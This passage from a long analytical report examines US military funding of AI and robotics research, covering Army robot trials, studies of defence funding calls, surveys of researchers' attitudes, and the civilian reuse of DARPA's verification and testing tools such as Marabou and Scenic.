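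ARL has since tested companies' robots as well, beginning in July 2022 with three companies at its first Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment, held at its robotics campus in Maryland (Aerospace & Defense Technology, 2023). The most recent university trials in the public record are the ArtIAMAS field experiment of August 2025 and the demonstrations at ARL's Autonomy and Robotics Day in August 2026. According to Vance, the demonstrations included ways for soldiers to direct teams of aircraft and ground robots. ARL does not appear to have published the number of runs or failures from either event, so the trials of 2014 and 2019 remain better evidence of what university software can do outdoors.

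### What twenty runs can establish

Suppose a robot fails in a proportion p of its runs, and the runs are independent and equally difficult. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 runs, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.861, so p is 0.139. A robot that completes all 20 runs could still fail about one mission in seven. The simpler 3/n rule gives 0.15, which is slightly too high because the rule is most accurate for large n.

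| Runs, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The Army's robots succeeded in 11 of 17 runs in 2014, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 38 to 86 per cent for the success rate. They failed in one of 12 trials in 2019, so the failure rate in that test could be as high as 34 per cent. These ranges are probably too narrow. In 2014, ARL mixed four missions of different difficulty, changed the video settings after the first run and shortened one of the routes after the seventh.

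Short trials are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that affects one run in five has a 98 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 17 runs, while a fault that affects one in a hundred has only a 16 per cent chance. Short trials therefore suit a research programme whose engineers want to know what to fix next. They are a poor basis for letting a robot drive among people, because a fault that injures someone once in a hundred missions would be unacceptable and would probably not show up.

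ARL has run much larger trials than the 17 runs of 2014, which covered only about 600 metres in total. In fiscal 2003 it tested self-driving technology for a planned armed robotic vehicle in 646 missions over about 560 kilometres, according to a collection of abstracts from SPIE, the optics society that published the results. The Army used the 2003 trials to decide whether the technology was mature enough for a major vehicle programme, so it needed stronger evidence than researchers looking for faults. Success in all 646 missions would have suggested a failure rate below half a per cent, though only for vehicles that drove themselves and did not have to interpret spoken or written orders.

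### ARL as funder and evaluator

ARL paid for the alliance and judged its results. ARL's assessment team designed the trials after discussing the technology with the developers. The team tested whole robots because researchers could not fully assess a component until it had to work with the others. Dean and DiBerardino write that good and bad outcomes alike were "simply results" that researchers could use to improve their work.

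In the 2013 trials, an observer graded each run as it happened, evaluators later checked the robot's plans against what it had perceived, and the developers diagnosed the failed runs, according to *Assessment of Navigation Using a Hybrid Cognitive/Metric World Model* (Lennon, Bodt and colleagues, 2015). The developers knew the software best, but they also had a reason to blame a flat battery rather than a flawed algorithm. Of the 26 people who signed the Army's report on the 2014 trials, 20 worked for organisations in the alliance.

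ARL also had an interest in the outcome. The 2014 trials took place about six months before the end of the first five years, when ARL presumably had to decide whether to fund five more, and a poor result could have made that harder to justify. But the Army would suffer if the robots failed in service, and ARL published its unsuccessful runs in detail, including some embarrassing ones. There is little sign that it hid failures. The bigger risk is that ARL and the developers together chose missions the robot could handle.

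An outside body can reduce that risk. In 2007 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, helped ARL test eight programs that detect pedestrians from a moving vehicle. The agency tracked the pedestrians by radio, so evaluators could compare each program's detections with the pedestrians' actual positions. In an earlier test with mannequins and vehicles, the three most promising programs had detected 64 to 85 per cent of them. These studies dealt with safety much more directly than the 2014 missions, because the evaluators counted the people a robot failed to detect.

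The National Academies' *Sciences for Maneuver* describes another outside review, in which a panel assessed ARL's vehicle intelligence research in July 2015. The panel thought highly of the work on people and robots, but found that some researchers could not identify the larger goals of their programme. It asked ARL to define success for the whole programme as well as for each project. The panel judged the research from presentations, so it could not confirm the success rates.

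### Raising trust and calibrating it

Soldiers get little use from a robot that works well if they ignore it, and a faulty robot is more dangerous if they believe everything it reports. To address both problems, researchers have to calibrate trust, meaning match it to how reliable the robot is in each situation, because simply raising trust would make the second problem worse.

If a robot recommends 20 routes, of which 14 are safe and six are blocked, an operator who accepts all 20 makes 14 good decisions. Another operator, who accepts 13 of the safe routes and one of the blocked ones, makes 18 good decisions (13 correct acceptances and five correct refusals). The second operator uses the robot better, even though she accepts fewer of its recommendations and would probably score lower on a questionnaire about trust.

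In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, led a team that included Jessie Chen of ARL. They combined the results of earlier studies to estimate how people, robots and their surroundings affect "perceived trust". They found that the robot itself mattered most, especially how well it performed, and suggested that better design could correct badly calibrated trust. But perceived trust measures how much people trust a robot, and cannot by itself show whether they trust it at the right times.

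Chen later led experiments on transparency, or how much a system reveals about its plans, reasoning and predicted outcomes. In one experiment, published by Mercado, Chen and colleagues in 2016, operators managed a group of unmanned vehicles using software that recommended plans. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions. As it revealed more, operators performed better and reported more trust, without a heavier workload. The performance result is better evidence of calibration than the rise in reported trust, because operators had to reject the software's advice when it was wrong, while misleading software could also raise reported trust.

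The operators in that experiment worked at a computer and were in no danger. The National Academies panel raised the same problem with ARL's simulations of trust in driverless vehicles, since earlier research had shown that people behave differently when they feel at risk. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues note in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers often define trust as making oneself vulnerable to someone or something else, but often overlook vulnerability when they study trust.

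Experiments with soldiers in the field are more realistic, and the National Academies panel praised ARL for running them. Some ARL researchers had spent weeks living with soldiers and found research topics that way. In one project, soldiers received messages through vibrations on a belt, which left their eyes free. The panel called this a clear success, but pointed out that the messages could have come from a person, so the experiment showed little about trust in robots. The panel wanted scenarios with threats and unexpected disruptions.

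ARL could measure calibration in such scenarios by recording how often soldiers stop a robot that is about to fail and how often they interrupt one that is doing well. SARA's measures counted both as interventions.

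## Studies of funding calls and of researchers' own views

The SARA calls show how one laboratory turned a military need into a research task. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) looked for patterns across thousands of defence funding calls issued over 16 years. They concluded that agencies and academics draw each other into research for war, often labelled basic research.

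### From 46,175 calls to a few dozen

Widder and colleagues began with 46,175 calls from grants.gov, the federal government's public site for grants. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department and discarded all files that weren't PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. The discarded files were mostly instructions, templates and budget worksheets, though a few contained parts of calls.

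The researchers used software to help them choose what to read. A search engine found documents by keyword, date or agency. Another program grouped calls with nearly identical titles by counting how many characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into another. "Faculty Fellowship 2016" becomes "Faculty Fellowship 2017" by replacing one character, so the program would group them. The researchers used these groups to find programmes that the department reissues regularly.

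Widder and colleagues also built a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. One topic might give high probabilities to "training", "network" and "data", and another to "radar", "target" and "sensor". The software estimates which mixture would most plausibly have produced a document's words, perhaps 70 per cent of one topic and 30 per cent of the other. The number of topics has to be chosen by people, and they settled on 40 because fewer topics were too broad and more were too narrow to recognise.

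The findings come from close reading. The researchers followed three programmes that the department labels basic research: MURI, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship for individual professors, and the Minerva Research Initiative for social science. They also searched DARPA's calls from 2010 to 2023 for "AI" and read a selection of the 101 results. They cite about 35 documents in all, or roughly one in 200 of the collection.

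### Basic research with a military purpose

In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship, the department invited "blue sky" research with no particular application. But it required the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and said it hoped to train students for the defence workforce. Other calls are more specific. ARO asked historically Black colleges for research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and mentioned that the results could support artillery targeting. Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with a route to applied funding later.

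Widder and colleagues argue that the Department of Defense's funding calls steer basic research towards military ends. In their account, applicants learn to see problems as the department does, because relevant proposals are more likely to win funding. Applicants can also feel that their work has nothing to do with weapons, because it is called "basic".

Like the SARA calls, these are better evidence of what officials wanted than of what applicants did. A mathematician could add a paragraph about national security to a proposal for a theorem she already planned to prove, much as officials reworded their projects after the Mansfield Amendment. Naming a military use also does not always change the research, since a more accurate lidar would help both to measure forests and to locate targets.

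### One small problem

Widder and colleagues' second claim is that officials use both the successes and the failures of a method to justify more funding. Typically, they praise the method, concede that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and ask for research to fix this. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" caveat. In an early example from 2011, officials wrote in a MURI topic that game theory was useful but described "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. In a 2021 topic, they praised reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that this success would carry over to practical problems.

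In 2017 and 2018, officials were much harsher about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They wrote of its "crippling fragility" and implied that it needed too much data to control military systems. Several calls excluded it.

The tone of the funding calls changed around 2020. In a MURI topic that year, officials cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, although those cars were still in limited trials. In a 2021 topic, they predicted, without evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. Both topics still included serious criticisms, such as that tiny disturbances could defeat deep learning and that there were few guarantees about how it would behave. Widder and colleagues conclude that officials had come to regard AI as inevitable while knowing its faults.

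Deep learning had also improved in those years, so some officials may have changed their minds on the evidence. Or the pessimists of 2018 and the optimists of 2020 could have been different people, since the three services each contribute MURI topics.

The fellowship's neuroscience topic is a better example of a change in direction, because the programme and the heading stayed the same while the research under them changed. In 2016 the department wanted to help soldiers cope with lost sleep and too much information, and to develop brain-machine interfaces for people recovering from brain injuries. In later calls it wanted neuroscientists to find new ideas for AI, and it wanted the interfaces to connect soldiers to AI systems. A neuroscientist who worked on recovery from injury would have had good reason to look for funding elsewhere or change her subject.

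### Who recruits whom

Widder and colleagues describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which academics take up military problems to get funding and agencies also borrow problems and methods from academics. In successive versions of a Minerva call, for example, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then popular with researchers. The account combines Forman's view that patrons led scientists with Kevles's view that scientists led patrons.

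According to Widder and colleagues, new techniques appeared in the calls soon after academics took them up. One of their examples is a 2024 topic on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake data and another tries to detect it. This example fits poorly because researchers had invented these networks ten years earlier, but the delay doesn't weaken the argument much, since the agency was still following the academics.

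The two sides may recruit each other without having equal power. In *A Transversable Path*, a letter to The Scientist, Barnes recalled being "appalled at the power I wielded" as a junior officer when he was the Defense Department's contracting officer on several university contracts. One letter from a critic of weapons research can't show how officers usually behaved, but it concerns decisions about particular contracts, which funding calls alone don't show.

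Jewish Currents (2025) criticised scientists for responding to the Trump administration's research cuts by stressing their service to national power, even though much of the threatened money was not military. In Inside Higher Ed, Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security, compared the department's search for talent on campus to a parasite feeding on its host, but Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought it simplistic to portray the department as so focused on war.

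### Testing the argument

The study most needs a civilian comparison. Any funder has to explain why a field is promising and why it still needs money, so National Science Foundation officials presumably write "one small problem" passages too. Widder and colleagues could have drawn a comparison from the 36,883 calls from other agencies that they filtered out of their collection.

Suppose readers counted how many of 200 defence calls and 200 civilian calls on computing, all chosen at random, contained the caveat. If 60 per cent of the defence calls and 55 per cent of the civilian ones did, the 5-point gap would be well within the sampling error of about 10 points, and the caveat would look like a habit of people who write funding calls. If only 20 per cent of the civilian calls contained it, the claim that it is particular to military funding would be much stronger.

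Funding calls can also differ from the awards that follow. An agency could publish a topic full of battlefield examples and then fund the least military proposal it received, or do the opposite. The measures ARL suggested for SARA largely ignored safety, but ARL still funded some work that could support an assurance case. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that investigating awards would deepen their study.

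The researchers call their analysis "indicative", not comprehensive. For the DARPA section, they chose calls that mentioned both AI and the battlefield, so that section cannot show how common such calls are. They are also open about their views. The acknowledgements pointedly thank Carnegie Mellon for its enthusiasm for the military, which partly inspired the study, and Gururaja discloses that military money supports some of his work. Their strong views do not make the quotations wrong, and they supply the cited documents so that others can check them, but a sceptical reader might have chosen a different 35 calls.

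A computing facility that the University of Michigan plans with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, could eventually provide a firmer test. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, predicts that the partnership will turn scientific computing at the university away from non-military questions. Somebody could check this prediction in a few years by comparing the publications of Michigan's researchers with those of researchers at similar universities.

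### Fragility as a reason for assurance

Officials who admit that AI is fragile also give themselves a reason to fund research on how it fails. On this reading, the "one small problem" passages created much of the demand for assured autonomy. The dates of DARPA's programmes are consistent with this. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017, while officials elsewhere in the Defense Department were complaining that deep learning was fragile. In 2021, DARPA asked for machine learning that would help vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events their designers had not foreseen. It issued its call for ANSR, the neuro-symbolic programme, in 2022.

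The timing alone does not prove that one led to the other. Admitting a fault can also lead an agency away from assurance. The officials who excluded deep learning from their funding calls responded to its weakness by looking for other methods, which did not make deep learning safer.

Widder and colleagues discuss the ANSR call as another example of the caveat, since DARPA conceded in it that high levels of autonomy "remain elusive". They and the defenders of assurance research could both be right about the call, because DARPA wanted evidence that autonomous systems deserved trust, and wanted that trust so that the department would adopt more of them. It listed benefits including faster missions and less mental effort for soldiers.

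Whether assurance reduces harm depends on how many machines the Army would have used without it. Suppose the Army would field 100 vehicles without assurance, each with a 5 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, so that five injuries are expected. If assurance cuts the risk to 1 per cent and the Army still fields 100, the expected number falls to one. If the Army fields 1,000 because the risk is lower, the expected number rises to ten. The Army's order to give priority to fielding autonomous vehicles by fiscal 2028 makes the case in which it fields the same number either way somewhat more likely, because the order suggests that commanders will not wait for researchers to finish.

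### What language researchers remember

Interviews can show how researchers experienced funding, which funding calls cannot. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch, Widder and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, between November 2022 and May 2023. Each interview lasted about an hour, and 82 per cent of the people invited agreed to take part.

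Senior researchers remembered an early period of "patient money", when DARPA required neither deliverables nor a statement of work. They built small demonstrations, which colleagues judged by whether any machine had done the same thing before. Later DARPA made measured performance a condition of funding, and researchers had to run the same tests every year. One participant credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001, and summed up his approach as "show me the metrics".

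Some participants regretted the change because they believed DARPA had stopped supporting ideas that did not score well immediately. They thought this contributed to the neglect of neural networks, now the field's dominant technique, until 2011. Others welcomed the tests. One said that comparing results brought people together to exchange ideas, and another said that measurement helped researchers give up elegant methods that worked poorly.

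The interviews suggest that an agency can redirect a field without naming a new topic, by changing what it counts as success. ARL did something similar when it scored robots by how seldom they needed help. However, the history is more complicated than the recollections. Other participants named two DARPA programme managers as important, and Gururaja and colleagues cite a tribute to one of them that dates a change in priorities to the mid-1980s. George Heilmeier was already demanding milestones from AI researchers in 1975, so patient funding can't have been available everywhere or all the time.

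In their later study of funding calls, Widder and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that DARPA's change affected the course of the field. It probably did, but participants attributed the rise of standard tests partly to the spread of statistical methods at the same time and partly to the field growing too large for people to judge work by reputation. The sample also consists of people who stayed in the field. Everyone interviewed had at least three publications in it, and participants recommended one another. Someone who left in 2002 because her grant ended would know a lot about redirection but was unlikely to be among the 26 people interviewed.

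### Surveys of AI researchers and engineers

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. CSET's *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed AI staff at American companies. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, later surveyed software engineers. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares RAND's results with those of CSET's survey.

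| Survey | People asked | When | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Conference authors, mostly academics | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | AI staff at US companies | March–May 2020 | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | Engineers from leading universities, technology companies and defence contractors | 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% |

Among the conference authors, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for military surveillance tools and 6 per cent for military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. Most also supported Google's 2018 decision to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse images with AI, after thousands of the company's employees protested.

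Respondents who did their research in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 out of 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public. Of all respondents, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues defined safety to include making systems more robust and more faithful to their operators' intentions, which is close to a description of assured autonomy. The published results do not show whether respondents would accept military funding for safety research.

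The Pentagon's Minerva programme helped to fund this survey, a small example of defence money supporting research whose findings were unflattering to the department and perhaps unwelcome.

Company staff were more favourable. In the CSET survey, 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects with defence funding, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. The most popular benefit was the chance to work on interesting problems, and the most common worry was how the department would use the results. About two-fifths said a stronger commitment to safety would make them more willing to take part.

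Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the purpose of a hypothetical contract. Of the people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 per cent of those who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Only 19 people read the headset description, so the true figure could be from about 20 to 67 per cent. The headsets are also a mild example of battlefield technology, and more people might have been unwilling to work on a targeting system.

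A majority of survey respondents said they would be more willing to take defence work if the money were only for basic research. This supports the claim by Widder and colleagues that the label "basic research" reassures people. Another, less troubling explanation is that basic researchers usually have more freedom to publish and to choose their problems. When asked for reasons not to take defence work, some respondents named limits on publishing or on their control over a project's direction.

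RAND's respondents were comfortable with many military uses of AI, including auditing accounts, managing supplies and intercepting unmanned weapons, but 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. RAND asked about comfort, whereas CSET had asked about willingness to do the work, and an engineer might be comfortable with a project but unwilling to work on it.

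Very few people answered the two industry surveys, and they may differ from those who didn't. Suppose 23 per cent of CSET's respondents were negative. If opponents of defence work were half as likely as everyone else to reply, the true share would be about 37 per cent. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 13 per cent. Aiken and colleagues found that their respondents resembled the wider workforce in location, employer size and type of work, but could not compare opinions. The response rate is also uncertain, since CSET later gave a different figure, 1.4 per cent from 164 replies, without explaining the change.

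Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of technical staff since RAND's. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 2,200 American adults, commissioned by the advocacy group ARI. At the time, the Pentagon had barred the use of Anthropic's AI model because the company would not allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The poll is a poor guide to what researchers think now, because it covered the public, and in the earlier surveys the public trusted the military much more than researchers did. Those surveys also predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, either of which may have changed many people's views.

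### Refusing the money

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at Michigan, is among the best-known people in AI to refuse all military funding. He was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and became a Quaker in 1975. As a student at MIT he studied how a robot could build a map of its surroundings from what it sensed, and DARPA paid for a year of research after his doctorate. Dana Mackenzie writes in *A Focus on Trust* that the only sponsors Kuipers could then find for the work were agencies that wanted it for cruise missiles. He did not want his life's work to contribute to war, so he decided never to take military money again.

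Kuipers refuses military funding even for harmless projects, which means giving up some good research. He told Trinity News, the student newspaper of Trinity College Dublin, that military agencies do fund "virtuous research". But he regards his refusal as a testimony, which has to be "clear and visible to be useful". If he accepted money for a medical robot and turned it down for a missile, other people would have to study his grants to learn what he believed.

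The argument holds even if refusal stops no weapon, because the testimony would be just as clear if DARPA gave the money to the next applicant. But testimony needs an audience, so the argument is stronger for a prominent professor than for a student whose decision nobody notices.

Kuipers was also able to keep to his rule because he found plenty of other work on common-sense knowledge, and he supervised 37 doctoral students. Joanna Bryson, another AI researcher, had fewer options. Bryson (2016), in *Why I took military funding*, recalls that battlefield robotics was the only work in her area, systems AI, that the United States was funding between 2000 and 2002. She was unwilling to do it and took a job in England, largely for that reason. She may be exaggerating when she says "only", but her account suggests that military funding may lead researchers to leave the country so they can stay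 in their field, an effect that a study of American grant holders would miss.

### Accepting it

Bryson did later accept money from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which approached her in 2008, for a project on how cultures vary. She believed that American planners had made mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq that led to many deaths, and that a better understanding of culture might have prevented some of those mistakes. She was also happy to help people in the military who saw understanding as useful for peace.

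Bryson also argued that refusing a grant cannot keep useful research out of military hands. She already published her code, and anyone could use it. A colleague who studied the evolution of language objected that she had chosen the subject precisely because nobody could use it for good or ill. Bryson found this ironic, since she had based her Air Force proposal on her own work on the same subject.

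Bryson agrees with Widder and colleagues that calling research "basic" does not separate it from its uses. Widder and colleagues conclude that academics must confront their part in American military power. Bryson concludes that she should judge a project by its likely effects, and that some military projects are acceptable by that standard.

Others still rely on the distinction. In a discussion of *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded project on AI alignment, a defender of the project pointed out that it was 6.1 research, which he or she called "the same category as NSF grants". That is a fair description of the kind of work, but it does not address the objection to DARPA choosing the topic, because a civilian agency with the same money might have chosen another one.

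Mathematicians had a similar argument in December 2020. In *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”* (2020), Jade Master argued that the Pentagon wants access to the mathematical community as well as to its theorems. John Baez replied that he had avoided grants for most of his career but had used a DARPA-funded subcontract to support a student. Supporting students is probably the most pressing reason for many professors to accept such money, since a tenured professor risks little by refusing it but her student may lose a salary.

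The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno defends military research more directly. He told Scientific American, in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, that the United States has a right to defend itself and to seek advantages over possible enemies. Someone who accepts that premise but won't do the necessary research has to explain why other people should do it. The premise doesn't make every project acceptable, and a supporter of national defence could still refuse to work on a weapon she thought would make war more likely.

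*My life as a NATO collaborator* (Borenstein 1989) gives the reason for working with the military that best fits assurance research. Borenstein, a pacifist and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who had marched against the Vietnam War at 15, recalls telling a military officer that some of his ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer replied that Borenstein should come in that case, because they wanted to know about any dangers, and he took part. A critic who stays away can still publish warnings but may never see the plans that most need them. One who takes part should first find out whether she will be allowed to publish what she learns.

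## Publications and civilian use as evidence of direction

Bryson thinks researchers should judge a military project by its likely effects. Some effects of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme are already visible, because other people have used its tools and most of the papers name their funders. These records show where a tool came from and who used it later, but seldom how much each funder gave.

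### A verifier with many funders

DARPA's programme lists Marabou, a verifier developed at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, among its products. Marabou grew out of an earlier tool, Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested on the 45 collision-avoidance networks that Vanderbilt's researchers later used to test NNV. Reluplex solved all eight simple problems in a test on two of these networks, while the best of five existing solvers solved three. It also found a case in which a network's output contradicted the table of advice it was supposed to imitate, confirming a fault seen in simulations.

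| Stage | Defence funder named | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | None | Intel |
| Marabou, on the DARPA programme's website | DARPA | Federal Aviation Administration, National Science Foundation, Ford, Intel, Siemens, General Electric and others |
| Marabou 2.0, 2024 | None | National Science Foundation, Ford, the European Union, public funders in Israel, Britain and China, and others |

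The Reluplex paper appeared in February 2017, six months before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, so the programme did not draw these researchers into the subject, though it may have helped them go further. *Marabou*, on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, lists eleven sources of support without giving amounts, so DARPA could have paid for most of the tool or very little of it. Anyone may improve open-source software, and American defence money has supported a tool that a Chinese state agency also helps to develop.

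Marabou had to become much more flexible before it could be widely used outside the original group. The first version handled only two kinds of nonlinear operation inside a network. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that handles more than ten and reads the file format most other verifiers use. On 745 test problems, this version typically used 57 megabytes of memory, compared with 604 for an early version. It can also write out some of its proofs for a separate program to check, and did so for 113 of 180 collision-avoidance problems.

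Researchers have since used Marabou on a program that schedules jobs on large computers. They proved that users usually could not get their jobs run sooner by misstating what they needed, but found some cases where this worked. Others used it to find endless loops in a robot's navigation, some of which they observed on a real robot. Engineers at Collins Aerospace applied it to a Boeing network for avoiding collisions. According to Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the network correctly turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

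### A wildfire detector from a defence company

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to state a useful property. The researchers worked with Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, to check an airborne wildfire detector. They used α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, although three of them had helped develop Marabou. Any influence from DARPA's funding would therefore have come through their experience rather than the software.

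The detector compares two infrared images of 25 by 25 pixels, or 1,250 numbers in all. Nobody can write down a formula for every picture of a fire, so the team took a real background b and a fire pattern t, and put an extra layer in front of the network:

L(s) = b + s·t.

Here s is the strength of the fire's signal. The verifier now has to consider one number instead of 1,250. If f is the detector's score, the first property says that strengthening the fire must not lower the score below its starting value:

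f(L(s)) ≥ f(L(1)) for every s from 1 to 2.

The second property requires the detector to recognise a fire even when the sensor blurs it, within the manufacturer's tolerances. This involves four numbers: two for the fire's position, one for the blur and one for its strength.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger fire does not lower the score | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
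| The detector recognises a blurred fire | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

Each failure in the second row is a missed fire, but the 877 failures in the first row may be less serious than they look. If the score drops from 0.97 to 0.96 and the alarm sounds at 0.5, the detector still reports the fire.

The verifier reached its four-hour limit on 62 per cent of the blur tests. It found counterexamples in 44 seconds on average but needed more than two hours for a proof, so most of the unresolved cases may be safe. That is only a guess, and a fire service would want to know whether they are safe.

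Whether this is civilian use is also debatable. The Elbit engineers work in a division for surveillance and electronic warfare, and a network that picks faint hot spots out of aerial infrared images could have military uses too.

### A pedestrian on a test track

Scenic and VerifAI, the tools that Berkeley's researchers used on Boeing's taxiing aircraft, have a clearer civilian record. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a collaboration with LG Electronics and a California branch of the American Automobile Association that used both tools to test a self-driving car. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, hesitated and went on. The tests varied when the dummy set off, how far it went before hesitating and how long it waited. VerifAI searched for dangerous combinations in a simulator, and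 the team repeated some of the simulated tests on a real track.

Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track. The other 6.7 per cent were unsafe on the track, and they matter most because an engineer who relied on the simulator would have approved them. The team chose representative cases of a single manoeuvre, so this rate could be quite different in other tests.

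The paper acknowledges DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, the National Science Foundation, a road safety research centre, Toyota and Berkeley Deep Drive. To use the tools on a real car, the team had to build a digital copy of the track from hundreds of gigabytes of laser and camera data and adapt each simulated test to the limits of the equipment that moved the dummy.

Boeing, Meta, Deutsche Bahn and Toyota now use Scenic, according to UCSC OSPO's *Scenic*, a list of student projects from the open-source office at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Scenic's own developers wrote the list, and they do not say how heavily each company uses Scenic. They acknowledge that Scenic cannot properly represent a flyover because its roads are flat, and that VerifAI's documentation is relatively poor.

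They also still wanted a student to write a library of aviation scenarios, although one for driving already existed. DARPA's programme had used Scenic for an aircraft, so civilian interest in cars seems to have influenced the tool's development at least as much as DARPA did.

### Monitors and aviation regulators

Runtime monitors moved from civilian research into defence as well as in the other direction. Galois wrote monitors for DARPA's programme in Copilot, a language that came from joint work with NASA. NASA's *AI Verification Tools* describes another monitor, R2U2, and a program called AdaStress that learns where a complex system is most likely to fail. Collins proposes a runtime assurance design based on ASTM F3269-17, a civilian standard for unmanned aircraft.

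In a demonstration with Boeing test aircraft, Collins' monitor predicted the outcomes of a neural network's plan for avoiding another aircraft and of a backup plan, then chose between them. One of the tests used an intentionally defective network. Cofer gives no success rate and does not say who paid for the demonstration, though Boeing and Collins had worked together in DARPA's programme.

Civilian aircraft also have to satisfy regulators. Cofer suggested starting with networks whose failure would have only minor effects, and with small networks that read a few sensor values, which engineers might be able to assure even for the most critical functions. He did not think image-processing networks could meet the strictest requirements yet. The European regulator, EASA, reached a similar view of the tools after working with Collins on a network that estimates how long an aircraft's bearings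 will last. Its *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal verification could support certification, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks.

Engineers also have to define the conditions in which a network will operate. They usually record the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. Liu argues in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that many of these combinations never occur, because real sensor readings are often related.

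Suppose two sensor readings each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. The usual method covers the whole square, which has an area of 1. The possible combinations cover only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so 81 per cent of the square is irrelevant, and a counterexample found there would be meaningless. Liu's alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training data. This leaves less to verify, but a broken sensor may produce a combination outside the hull, and engineers would need a monitor to detect it.

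### Uptake by the Pentagon's testers

The Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees realistic trials of new weapons, was following DARPA's programme by May 2022, but its description of the work does not show that it used the tools. The office later sponsored university research on how to move new technology into testers' everyday practice, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025). The need for such a study suggests that testers do not automatically adopt tools that work.

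In September 2025, a different Pentagon office, responsible for tests during development, published a guidebook for government teams that test autonomous systems (Department of War, 2025). Its best practices include runtime assurance, continuous testing, and trials that mix real and simulated equipment. Runtime assurance is a central idea of DARPA's programme, but it was already in a civilian aviation standard, so its inclusion in the guidebook is weak evidence of the programme's influence.

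### What the tools leave out

The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal gives a rough picture of what the programme's researchers studied. It has 26 entries, with Scenic listed twice. Eight are under formal verification, and others cover monitoring, fault recovery, control and resistance to attacks. One is a method for steering robots around people. None of the short descriptions mentions deception by a model or checking whether a system has learned the wrong goal.

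Deception is absent from this research because a network that turns a picture into a steering angle cannot detect that engineers are testing it, so it cannot mislead them on purpose. Even the search drone could learn a mistaken goal, but DARPA's researchers mostly took the specification as given.

Researchers gave some attention to effects on bystanders, but this seems to have depended on their partners. Berkeley's team worked with Boeing to test whether an aircraft stayed near a painted line, then used the same tools with a motoring organisation to test whether a car would hit a pedestrian. DARPA helped fund both projects. ARL's suggested measures for SARA did not cover bystanders.

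### Counting papers by funder

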